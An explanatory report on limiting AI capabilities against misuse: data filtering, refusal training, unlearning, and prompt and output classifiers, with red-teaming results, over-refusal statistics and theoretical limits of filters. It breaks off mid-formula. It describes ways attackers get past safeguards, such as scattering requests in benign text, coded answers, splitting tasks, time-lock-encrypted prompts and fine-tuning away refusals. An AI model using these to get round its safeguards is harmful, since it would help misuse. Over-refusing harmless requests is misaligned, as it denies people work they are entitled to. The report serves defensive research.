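# Restricting what AI models can do: at the prompt, in training or afterwards, and when it is justified

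## What does it mean to restrict a model's capability, and where can it be done?

A capability restriction is any measure that limits what an AI model can do, what it will do, or who may use its capabilities. Developers of generative models (systems that produce text, images, audio or computer code on request) use such restrictions mainly against misuse. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetent use. They concede that "harmful" is a value judgement, and they keep to cases that large parts of society would agree are harmful, such as designing toxins or faking sexual images of real people.

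Most of the capabilities at issue are dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. Suppose three people ask a chatbot, in the same words, how a respiratory virus passes from person to person and why some strains spread more easily than others. One is a vaccine researcher, one is a student revising for an exam, and one wants to start an outbreak. Where a developer should place a restriction depends a good deal on how much anyone can find out about these three people at that point, and on how much stopping the attacker would hinder the researcher and the student.

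### From raw data to a running service

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a model into stages, starting with the collection and cleaning of training data. At this stage, a developer who wants a model to know little about engineering viruses can remove documents on that subject, which is called data filtering. The next stage is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a vast body of text or images. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces the model's weights, the stored numbers that set the strength of each connection in the network. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Some researchers also intervene during pretraining by confining what the model learns about a subject to a part of the network that they can later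 remove.

Fine-tuning comes next and trains the existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it both to make the model helpful and to restrict it. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. Unlearning changes the weights so that the model no longer shows a chosen piece of knowledge or skill.

Developers then build the model into a system. In Bengio and colleagues' example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is the system around it, with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Restrictions at this stage don't change the model's weights. An input filter checks the request and an output filter checks the answer, usually with a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories (here, permitted and prohibited). Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* describes a system prompt as plain-language instructions that the developer loads ahead of the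 user's text and usually hides from the user. The provider also decides who gets an account, which version of the model that account can use, and what happens to users who keep triggering the filters.

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the AI governance research centre GovAI, divides current practice in a similar way, into safeguards applied to the model (data filtering and post-training) and safeguards applied at deployment (monitoring and access control). The paper also includes testing before release, which restricts nothing by itself but helps in choosing restrictions.

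### Never learned, suppressed or withheld

Say the attacker asks about the virus and gets nothing useful. There are several possible reasons, and people often run them together.

A developer can filter material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Rephrasing a question will not then draw the material out. However, *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) notes that a model can still produce information missing from its pretraining if later training teaches it or someone supplies it in the prompt. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most capable models, adds that a model may piece together a worrying capability from training items that each looked harmless.

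Alternatively, the model has learned the material, but something suppresses it. Refusal training teaches the model to decline but leaves the knowledge in the weights. A filter that applies to all users is also in this category, since the model can produce the answer but nobody receives it.

A provider can also leave the capability intact and withhold it only from certain users. The vaccine researcher would have got the full answer with an approved account.

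Users may not be able to tell from a chat whether a capability has been suppressed, was never learned or is being withheld from them, but these restrictions can fail in different ways. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, may defeat suppression but can't extract a capability the model never learned. Further training can give the model the capability in both cases, and researchers call the amount of training required tamper resistance. Withholding fails when the wrong person gets access to an approved account.

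Unlearning is hard to classify. The Frontier Model Forum, in a report on mitigations, groups it with data filtering because both aim to keep the model from possessing harmful knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, likewise argue that an unlearned model has no hazardous knowledge to reveal even when a jailbreak succeeds. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue instead that a capability is extremely hard to remove once the base model has it, and they cite several studies in which a few steps of fine-tuning restored the "unlearned" material. Since unlearning often seems only to suppress a capability, it makes sense to count it as suppression until a particular method is shown to remove the capability.

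### Two meanings of "post-hoc"

The literature has no settled term for restrictions added after pretraining. Anderljung and Hazell use "post-hoc filters" to describe filters on the prompts that users type into DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. For Rathi and Radford, post hoc safeguards are all those applied after pretraining: refusal training, unlearning, and classifiers on inputs and outputs. A reader who assumes both papers use the term the same way could mistake a criticism of keyword filters for a criticism of refusal training.

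Here, a post-hoc restriction is one that a developer adds after the model has learned the capability, either to the weights (refusal training, unlearning) or to the outputs (output filters). A prompt-level restriction, such as an input filter or a system prompt, acts on the request. Developers add these late too, but they are a separate category because an input filter has to classify the request before the model has produced anything. A training-level restriction limits what the model learns in the first place, through the choice of data or through control over which parts of the model learn from it. Rules about user access are separate and can be combined with any of these.

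### The same question from three people

Data filtering happens before anyone asks the model a question. A filter can score a paper on viral transmission as risky or safe, but it can't account for who will ask about the subject, so the decision applies equally to all three askers, including the vaccine researcher. Unlearning has the same limit. Refusal training does slightly better because the model responds to the conversation, where the researcher can explain what the work is for. But the attacker can give the same explanation, and the developer can't check from the text alone whether it is true.

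A filter on the request works from that same text. A system prompt can add some context. For example, a company running an assistant for its own vaccine laboratory can describe the setting there, which is better evidence than a stranger's claim. A filter on the answer can also check the drafted reply, where much of the hazard lies. A paragraph on droplets and indoor air is fine for anyone to read, but a laboratory protocol may not be. However, the reply adds no information about the person who will read it.

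Only access rules take into account facts about the user, such as a verified identity, an employer or a record of past requests. Anderljung and Hazell suggest looking at behaviour across many outputs, since a user who consistently produces suspect content is more likely to be misusing the model than someone who does so once. The Frontier Model Forum notes that identity checks add friction, raise privacy concerns, fail against stolen identities and may exclude legitimate users who want to stay anonymous. The student, who has no laboratory to vouch for them, could easily fail such a check. A qualified virologist with bad intentions would pass, because verifying someone's identity doesn't establish their purpose.

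A false positive is a legitimate use wrongly blocked, and a false negative is a misuse that gets through. Because the three askers use identical wording, a filter that has only the question must treat them alike. Blocking all three stops the attacker but produces two false positives, while allowing all three produces one false negative. A more accurate classifier would not help here, because nothing in the text distinguishes the attacker from the other two.

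Real attackers are presumably far rarer than one in three, so a larger share of blocks would be mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives a million questions about viruses, 100 of them from attackers, and a filter catches 95% of the attackers' questions but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It stops 95 attempts, misses 5, and blocks 9,999 legitimate questions, so more than 99% of its blocks are mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the 95 attempts would have done. Anderljung and Hazell observe that harmlessness depends largely on context the developer often lacks. Partly for that reason, they generally prefer measures later in what they call the Misuse Chain, the steps from getting a capability to causing harm and facing the consequences.

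### Open and closed weights

All of this assumes that the developer is still running the model. The weights of a closed-weight model stay on the provider's machines, and users reach the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and decide which filters to run. Anderljung and Hazell report that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Clifford makes the same point about filters and system prompts in general, and cites an early study in which researchers reversed the safety fine-tuning of several Llama models (Meta's open-weight family) for under $200. The developer also can't reliably oversee what people do with the downloaded copies.

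People who download an open-weight model get only the restrictions built into its training data or weights. They can train against those too, but this takes more skill and computing power than leaving out a filter. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, a position paper, rates controls at the time of use as easy to modify, post-training as moderate, and pretraining as moderate to difficult, requiring very large amounts of computing power. The same ranking applies when developers need to correct a restriction. A developer can quickly fix a filter that is blocking vaccine questions, for much the same reason that someone running the model at home can leave the filter out.

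| Placement | What changes | Information it can use | Who can undo it | Can it differ between users? | Speed of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | What the model learns | Documents only, nothing about any asker | Anyone able to fine-tune the model on the missing material; in part, a user who supplies it in the prompt | Only if the developer trains separate models | Slow: new pretraining, or fine-tuning to add material back |
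| Weights (refusal training, unlearning) | What the model will answer, or how well | For refusals, the conversation, including claims nobody has checked; for unlearning, the subject alone | Anyone able to fine-tune; for one conversation, a successful jailbreak | Only through separate versions, or by unverified context | Moderate: another round of fine-tuning |
| Request (input filter, system prompt) | What reaches the model | The user's text and the operator's description of the setting | The operator; with open weights, anyone running the model; sometimes a jailbreak | Yes, if the operator ties it to accounts | Fast |
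| Answer (output filter) | What reaches the user | The request and the drafted reply | The operator; with open weights, anyone running the model; sometimes a jailbreak | Yes, if the operator ties it to accounts | Fast |
| User access | Who may use which model | Identity, employer, record of requests | The provider; someone with stolen credentials; no force once the weights are public | Yes | Fast for one account, slower for the checking procedure |

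Developers can combine methods from different rows of the table. Li and colleagues propose serving a model that has undergone unlearning to the public and the unrestricted model to approved users, such as virology researchers, so that a restriction made in the weights applies only to some users.

### WMDP, and what a proxy test can show

A direct test of whether a restriction works would be to ask the model for help with a weapon and have experts grade its answers. But a public collection of such questions and answers would itself help attackers. To avoid this problem, Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions that cost over $200,000 to make. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, gives the breakdown as 1,273 questions in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

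The designers sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard. Green is general knowledge that a model should keep, such as what mitochondria do. Red is the dangerous material itself, instructions for a weapon. The questions come from the yellow level in between, which covers expert knowledge that is a precursor to red material, closely related to it or a component of it. A question about how a virus spreads is green at textbook level, and moves towards yellow as it requires more expert detail on what makes a strain more transmissible. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The team removed anything that a specialist flagged as sensitive, and took legal advice on US export controls before publishing.

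Guessing gives a score of 25%. Before any restriction, Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, scored 65.5% on the biology questions, and the larger Yi-34B scored 76.3%. A restriction that works should push the score down towards 25% while leaving other scores unchanged. Researchers call the material the model should be bad at the forget set, and the material it should stay good at the retain set. They often use MMLU, a general test of roughly 14,000 questions across 57 subjects, as the retain set. An overall MMLU score can hide damage in individual subjects. In Li and colleagues' own unlearning experiment, the overall score held up fairly well, but performance on introductory virology, the student's subject, fell along with performance on the hazardous material.

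Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish to check whether a yellow score also reflects red knowledge. Zephyr-7B was about as accurate on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the public set tracks more dangerous knowledge. The check covers only biology, and the private questions came out of the same writing process in the same format, so it cannot show that the score tracks what a model could do outside a multiple-choice test.

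According to the test's designers, a model with a low score probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would need, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. A low score can also mislead, because a model can hold knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Li and colleagues therefore trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity to look for the missing answers, and these did only slightly better than chance. Retraining the model and testing it again is a harsher check, but they left it out of their threat model because the provider of a closed model can apply unlearning as the last step before serving it.

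Other researchers test removal on a subject less closely related to the dangerous one. Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. Medical knowledge is safe to test, and many exams cover it, but the results apply to dangerous capabilities only if a method that removes a broad, well-documented field also works on a narrow, dangerous one.

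None of these tests measures uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than without it. They also don't show the marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. Measuring uplift requires having people attempt the task with and without the model, which takes much more work than scoring 3,668 answers.

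## How well does checking prompts and outputs work?

A filter doesn't change the model's knowledge, so a WMDP score can't be used to tell whether the filter works. The usual test is red teaming, in which people, often paid, try to get prohibited answers out of the protected system. Whether the filter is practical to run depends on how many legitimate requests it blocks and how much computing it adds to each answer.

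### Instructions and word lists

The easiest restriction to add is a line in the system prompt. Clifford cites research in which directives such as "ignore harmful requests" reduced harmful outputs, but doesn't say by how much. But the developer's instruction and the user's request both reach the model as text, and the model itself has to resolve any conflict between them. If a user finds wording that makes the model disregard the instruction, nothing else blocks the request.

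A keyword list runs outside the model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that pattern matching is fast and always gives the same result for the same text, but misses anything that depends on context. A list containing the name of a toxin would block a hospital toxicologist's question that names it, but pass a request that describes the toxin without naming it. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of rule syntactic, as opposed to a semantic rule about what the text means. A provider can check with certainty whether a text obeys a syntactic rule, but a text can obey every such rule and still carry a harmful meaning. The strictest version would allow only inputs and outputs approved in advance, which would turn the model into a large lookup table.

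### Classifiers on the request and on the answer

Developers use language models as classifiers to judge what a text means. The simplest way is to ask an existing model whether the text is harmful. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this is easy to set up, but every check adds cost and delay, and a smaller, cheaper model may be less accurate. Developers can instead fine-tune a model for the job, as Google did with ShieldGemma and Meta with Llama Guard. Such a classifier gives the text a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks it. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate requests.

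An output classifier can check the answer itself, but chat services display text as the model produces it. If the classifier waits for the full answer, the user will already have seen it. To block text in time, the classifier has to assess an unfinished answer.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built a system that pairs an input classifier with an output classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe how they made it to target content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

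They begin with a "constitution", a set of written rules listing what to block and what to allow. The version for chemical weapons prohibits acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, and permits subjects such as common medicines, batteries and school chemistry. The team found that listing permitted subjects was essential for keeping wrongful refusals down.

A language model without refusal training then writes requests in all these categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team creates more examples by translating and rewording these and combining them with known jailbreaks. It also adds attacks invented by another model and ordinary harmless text. Because the examples come from the rules, the developer can respond to a new threat by editing the rules and generating new data, without collecting and labeling real cases.

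The last step is to fine-tune the two classifiers. The input classifier scores the whole request. The output classifier gives a new score after each token (a word or part of a word), estimating whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off as soon as a score passes the threshold. Since nobody can take back text that a user has already read, the highest score so far is what counts in practice. Training on that maximum alone is unstable, because only one token at a time then contributes to the learning. The team therefore trains on a blend,

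$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau),$$

where $z_t$ is the classifier's raw score at token $t$, $\sigma$ converts it to a probability, and $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. In a simulation with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, harmful information got out before the cut-off in 1.17% of them.

### The 2025 red teaming

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 were active. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. They chose this target because a novice trying to make a weapon needs detailed answers to many questions and can't tell which answers are wrong. The testers had ten CBRN questions, and a language model graded each answer against a checklist drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards.

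The team's central estimate of the effort is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so the paper's headline uses the more cautious figure of "over 3,000". None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of the unguarded model's answers, though nine contained more than six answers at that level. The best report contained five fully detailed answers, and the most successful tester obtained six across all their reports.

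But this prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. The paper's much better figures, 0.38 percentage points of added refusals and 23.7% more computing, come from a later version with smaller classifiers and rules that covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, that version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of types held back from training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. That is a good result, but human testers never had the chance to adapt their attacks to this version. With the same improved method and the broader CBRN rules, the false-positive rate on production traffic was about 1.74%.

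Replaying a sample of the testers' attacks against different set-ups gives some idea of what each layer contributed:

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| With refusal training | about 14% |
| With refusal training and an input classifier | 2% |
| With refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The starting figure is probably low because many testers had softened their questions until they were nearly harmless. Even so, refusal training did little to stop these attacks, and the input classifier accounted for most of the improvement.

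To connect such numbers with real harm, Sharma and colleagues imagine a process in which an attacker must get every step right. They assume a 95% chance of success per step with full detail and 50% with half the detail. If the classifiers let full detail through 60% of the time and half detail otherwise, the chance per step falls to 77%. They estimate that this cuts the attacker's chance of completing a 50-step process by five orders of magnitude. The benefit is much smaller for a five-step process, where the same assumptions give the attacker a 77% chance without the classifiers and 27% with them. The model also treats the steps as independent and gives the attacker no second try, so it seems wise to take it only as an illustration, which is how the team presents it.

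### Reading the whole exchange, at lower cost

Further testing exposed gaps in the paired design. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that some attackers got harmful requests past the input classifier by scattering them through harmless text. Others had the model answer in coded language that looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the question. Such attacks often make the model perform worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with another. The team was concerned by this difference because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

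Anthropic responded with the exchange classifier, which scores the request and then keeps scoring the request and reply together as the model writes. A coded answer looks much more suspicious next to the instruction that asked for the code. This design used about 50% more compute than the paired design.

To reduce the compute needed, the team put a smaller classifier in front, about a third of the size. It checks everything and passes roughly 10% of traffic to the larger one. The smaller classifier can raise many false alarms because a flag at this stage leads to a closer check, not a refusal. Together with newer models and engineering improvements, the two-stage design cut the compute used by the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4.

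The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. As a model processes text, it produces intermediate numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, Cunningham and colleagues put the addition at about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

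A single token can get a high score by chance, so the team averages scores over 16 tokens during training. Training also gives the most weight to the tokens that the probe rates as most likely to be harmful. Otherwise the probe would learn to flag the innocuous opening sentences that harmful and harmless answers share. The Frontier Model Forum adds that developers generally have to retrain probes for each new version of a model, and that probes may work poorly on cases unlike their training examples.

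In the finished system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to an ordinary classifier. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The combination works better than either part alone, apparently because a probe and a classifier make less similar mistakes than two classifiers do.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the four designs as follows. An attack is high-risk if it got more than five of eight CBRN questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

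| Design | Computing cost (paired design = 100) | High-risk attacks found | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The team reports a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. The reduction is about 29-fold relative to the paired design. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which the system scored a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026, without acting on it. The team contrasts this rate with the previous year's 0.38%. But its rebuilt version of the paired design refused only 0.073%, so most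 of the improvement came before the team added the exchange classifier and the probe. The probe mainly reduced the compute needed, rather than the refusal rate.

### What the testers failed to do

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. A universal jailbreak had to get all eight questions answered, with each answer scoring at least half of what an unguarded model's answer would score on the checklist. Nobody found one, but after 30 hours one tester found a high-risk attack that got substantial answers to six or seven of the questions. The system can therefore give dangerous answers even if it has no known universal jailbreak, and a partial jailbreak may be enough for someone who needs help with only one step of a process.

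The counts are also small. At the rate for the paired design, 198,000 queries would have produced three or four high-risk attacks, so finding only one could partly be luck. But Anthropic gave the later testers practice questions and the marking checklists, which should have made their work easier.

Tests of the paired design show why a clean record should not be relied on. In 2025, testers found no universal jailbreak for the prototype, which refused 44% of traffic. When they attacked a version with a tolerable refusal rate, they found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight questions at half detail, after an average of 27 hours of work. Testers found one such jailbreak for the single exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the two-stage version, but expert testers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

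Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking versions of the system, but they don't report those results separately. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026) found that a well-resourced attacker could evade the classifiers deployed on three Claude models with little loss in the models' capability. So the evidence that these filters work is considerably stronger for people attacking by hand than for attackers who can automate the search. The filters are still a useful barrier if most would-be attackers lack the skill or patience to evade them, but the evidence gives little reason to assume that they would stop a capable group.

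### Why most blocks are mistakes

Most blocks were mistakes in the earlier example of virus questions, and a far lower false-positive rate doesn't change that if misuse is rarer still. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service receives one million requests, of which 10 are misuse. Its filter catches 90% of misuse and blocks 0.05% of legitimate requests. It stops nine misuses, lets one through and refuses about 500 legitimate requests, so only about one block in 57 is correct. In general, the share of blocks that are correct is

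$$\frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)f},$$

where $p$ is the share of requests that are misuse, $c$ the share of misuse caught and $f$ the false-positive rate. When misuse is this rare, catching more of it hardly changes the result: a filter that caught all ten would be right one time in 51. Halving the false-positive rate would make it right one time in 29. With a false-positive rate of 0.38%, one block in about 423 would be correct.

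A filter that refuses one legitimate request in 2,000 may still be worth having if the subject is nerve agents. But these false alarms limit what a company can sensibly do after a block. Refusing one answer does an innocent user little harm, but automatic bans would remove about 500 innocent people along with at most nine guilty ones. Human reviewers could look at the 509 blocked requests, though hardly at all one million requests. The Frontier Model Forum thinks people are better at judging ambiguous cases, but warns that human review is slow and exposes private conversations.

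Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on traffic as a whole. Most users never ask about toxins or pathogens, so the rate for toxicologists could be much higher than the 0.05% average across all users.

A company also can't measure both kinds of error equally well. It can put an upper limit on wrongful refusals by counting all refusals on real traffic, since that count includes any misuse correctly stopped. It can't count the misuses that its filter missed, because nothing marked them as misuse. A figure like the 90% in the example therefore has to come from deliberate testing, and testers may not resemble real attackers.

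### What no filter can guarantee

A better classifier would improve these numbers, but there are theoretical reasons to think that some misuse will always get through. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a user can split a harmful task into innocent parts. Ransomware, for instance, encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to restore them. Many of its components also appear in ordinary programs, such as backup software that encrypts files. If the user asks for the components in separate conversations, a filter that judges one conversation at a time will find nothing wrong, even if it reads each conversation in full, because each is harmless on its own. The provider could block requests for the components, but that would also block a lot of normal programming.

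This argument depends on the user knowing which parts to request and how to fit them together, which Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge can be a strong assumption. A model that will print any letter of the alphabet could in principle help someone spell out any secret, but only if they already knew it. The problem is therefore most serious with people who have some expertise and want to save labour. A complete novice gets less help, unless the model also explains how the parts combine, which Glukhov and colleagues consider possible in practice.

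The same paper argues that a filter on the output alone can't work in general. If a model can encode its answer in a way the user can reverse, any harmless-looking text might be an encoded harmful one, so a filter that checks only the output must either allow everything or forbid everything. The proof requires a model that can reliably carry out arbitrary encodings, and it doesn't cover filters that also check the input, such as exchange classifiers. The result about splitting tasks still applies to those.

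For requests that contain programs, the paper also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science. It implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour falls into a forbidden class. The theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, and real computers are finite, but the long struggle to detect malicious software suggests that the problem is also hard in practice.

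Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to show that some prompts are beyond any fast filter. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computing to solve. In the version they use, the solver has to compute

$$r^{2^{T}} \bmod n,$$

where $n$ is the product of two large primes. Whoever chose the primes can take a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as anyone knows, has to perform $T$ squarings one after another, and extra machines don't speed this up.

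In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful instruction, and the key is the solution to a puzzle that takes a lot of computing time to solve. A prompt generator normally chooses at random among possible words. The attacker uses the puzzle and the encrypted instruction in place of those random choices, so the resulting prompt looks innocent. A model with enough computing time recovers the puzzle from the prompt, solves it, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter with much less time can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

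The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter is much faster than the model, and that the filter has no access to the model's internals. It also concerns a model built for the proof, which looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. The paper admits that such a model may be contrived, but argues that flaws of this kind have mattered before. In 2016 an attacker stole over $60 million by exploiting a weakness in the blockchain platform Ethereum that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. The comparison is fair as a warning, but the theorem shows only that prompt filters can't protect every possible model. How well they protect models that weren't designed to defeat them remains an open question.

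Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for outputs, which holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The result requires a setting where harm is hard to recognise, such as their example of a long business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. Where harm is easy to recognise, as it may be in a recipe for a bomb, they accept that an output filter is easy to build.

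Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety. Their proof about filtering prompts doesn't cover the probes in Anthropic's 2026 system, because the probes use the model's internals, but that doesn't show that the probes work. Glukhov and colleagues also leave such methods out of their analysis, though they expect guarantees to be hard to establish for these methods too.

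Providers can also use measures that don't depend on a single conversation. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls and monitoring of users, as in other areas of computer security where perfect detection is impossible. Clifford describes how a provider can respond to repeated blocks with a warning, reduced access or a ban. The Frontier Model Forum adds that logs let developers look for patterns that a filter missed, though users lose some privacy.

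Looking at an account's history can make a provider's suspicions more accurate. Suppose the invented million requests come from 100,000 accounts with ten requests each, and all ten misuses come from one account. If the provider investigates only accounts with at least two blocks, it will almost certainly catch the attacker, along with about one innocent account flagged by chance. About half of the accounts it investigates would then be guilty, whereas only one block in 57 is correct. This assumes that the filter's mistakes are random. A virologist whose work resembles misuse will trigger the filter repeatedly, and will look more suspicious the longer the provider watches. An attacker can also avoid building up a history by spreading requests over many accounts, unless the provider can tell that they belong to the same person.

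## Can a trained model be made to refuse or forget?

Refusal training and unlearning, unlike filters and account records, change a model's weights, so their effects carry over to every copy, including downloaded ones. Both methods also add little or nothing to the cost of each answer.

### What refusal training changes

Developers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a model to refuse. People compare answers to the same request, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones those people prefer. If they prefer a refusal over instructions for making a toxin, the model learns to refuse similar requests. But this training rewards or penalises only the model's output, so a model can do well by recognising and declining dangerous requests while keeping everything it knows about toxins.

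Attackers can often get around refusal training. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with refusal training, complied with 12.4% of the harmful requests when asked plainly. Its average compliance rate across plain requests and nine kinds of attack was 38.1%.

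Further training removes refusals quickly. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open-weight model that normally gives no response to harmful requests. Within ten training steps (each step updates the weights once, using a small batch of examples), its harmfulness score had passed 70%.

Refusal training can also cause over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, a model might refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a process on a server because "kill" sounds violent. A test made up only of harmful requests can't detect this, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Researchers therefore use sets of harmless requests that look alarming, such as XSTest. Zou and colleagues included XSTest in the material that their method had to leave undisturbed.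 This was sensible, but it means XSTest is no longer an independent test of the resulting model.

A user who gets a mistaken refusal can explain the request and try again, but explaining won't help if the developer has damaged the model's knowledge of the subject.

### Scrambling the activations

Li and colleagues developed an unlearning method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) alongside the WMDP questions. RMU trains the model so that one of its earlier layers passes useless activations to the later ones when the text is hazardous, and normal activations otherwise.

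The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison and picks a random direction $u$, which stays fixed throughout. Let $h(t)$ be the activations for token $t$ at the chosen layer of the model in training, and $h_0(t)$ the activations at the same layer of the frozen copy. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \operatorname*{mean}_{t \,\in\, \text{forget set}} \lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha \operatorname*{mean}_{t \,\in\, \text{retain set}} \lVert h(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2 .$$

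The first term pushes the activations for every hazardous token towards the same meaningless target, $c\,u$. The number $c$ makes this target large, because Li and colleagues found that later layers process unusually large activations poorly. The second term penalises changes to the original activations on harmless text, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Training changes only three layers.

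For biology, the forget set is made up of research papers that the question writers had drawn on. It doesn't contain the WMDP questions, so a lower score reflects more than the loss of those particular questions. The retain set is general text from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues had also collected specialist retain sets, but RMU worked better with text unlike the forget set, apparently because the model relearned the hazardous material from closely related text. But the Wikipedia text doesn't show the model which parts of virology to keep, which helps explain why the student's introductory virology suffered along with the hazardous material.

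The scores below are percentages before and after RMU. Guessing would give 25%. Another version of the paper gives starting biology scores one or two points higher for the first two models.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
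| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

These were good results for the time. On Zephyr-7B, three older methods lowered the general knowledge score by between 7 and 17 points, and none got the biology score below 43%. Li and colleagues didn't apply RMU to chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general capabilities.

Later work found a side effect of unlearning that average scores can hide. According to *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025), one token from the forget set can make an RMU-type model misbehave on an otherwise harmless question. The paper compares this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that disrupts a model's behaviour, and proposes adding random noise to fix it. The problem is similar to over-refusal but may confuse users more, because a vaccine researcher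 whose question happens to contain the wrong term may get nonsense instead of a recognisable refusal.

Newer methods score somewhat better on the usual tests. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a method that beats RMU on hazardous biology and cybersecurity in both models tested, with slightly higher MMLU accuracy.

### Circuit breaking

Zou and colleagues extended the idea behind RMU to harmful answers in general. They reasoned that attackers can word a request in endless ways, but the attacks have to lead the model into similar internal states before it writes a harmful answer. Their method, called circuit breaking, uses training to disrupt those states so that the developer doesn't have to anticipate every attack.

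Instead of pushing activations towards a random target, their preferred version pushes them away from their original direction. For a harmful text $x$, the training penalty is

$$\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{h(x)\cdot h_0(x)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert h_0(x)\rVert}\right),$$

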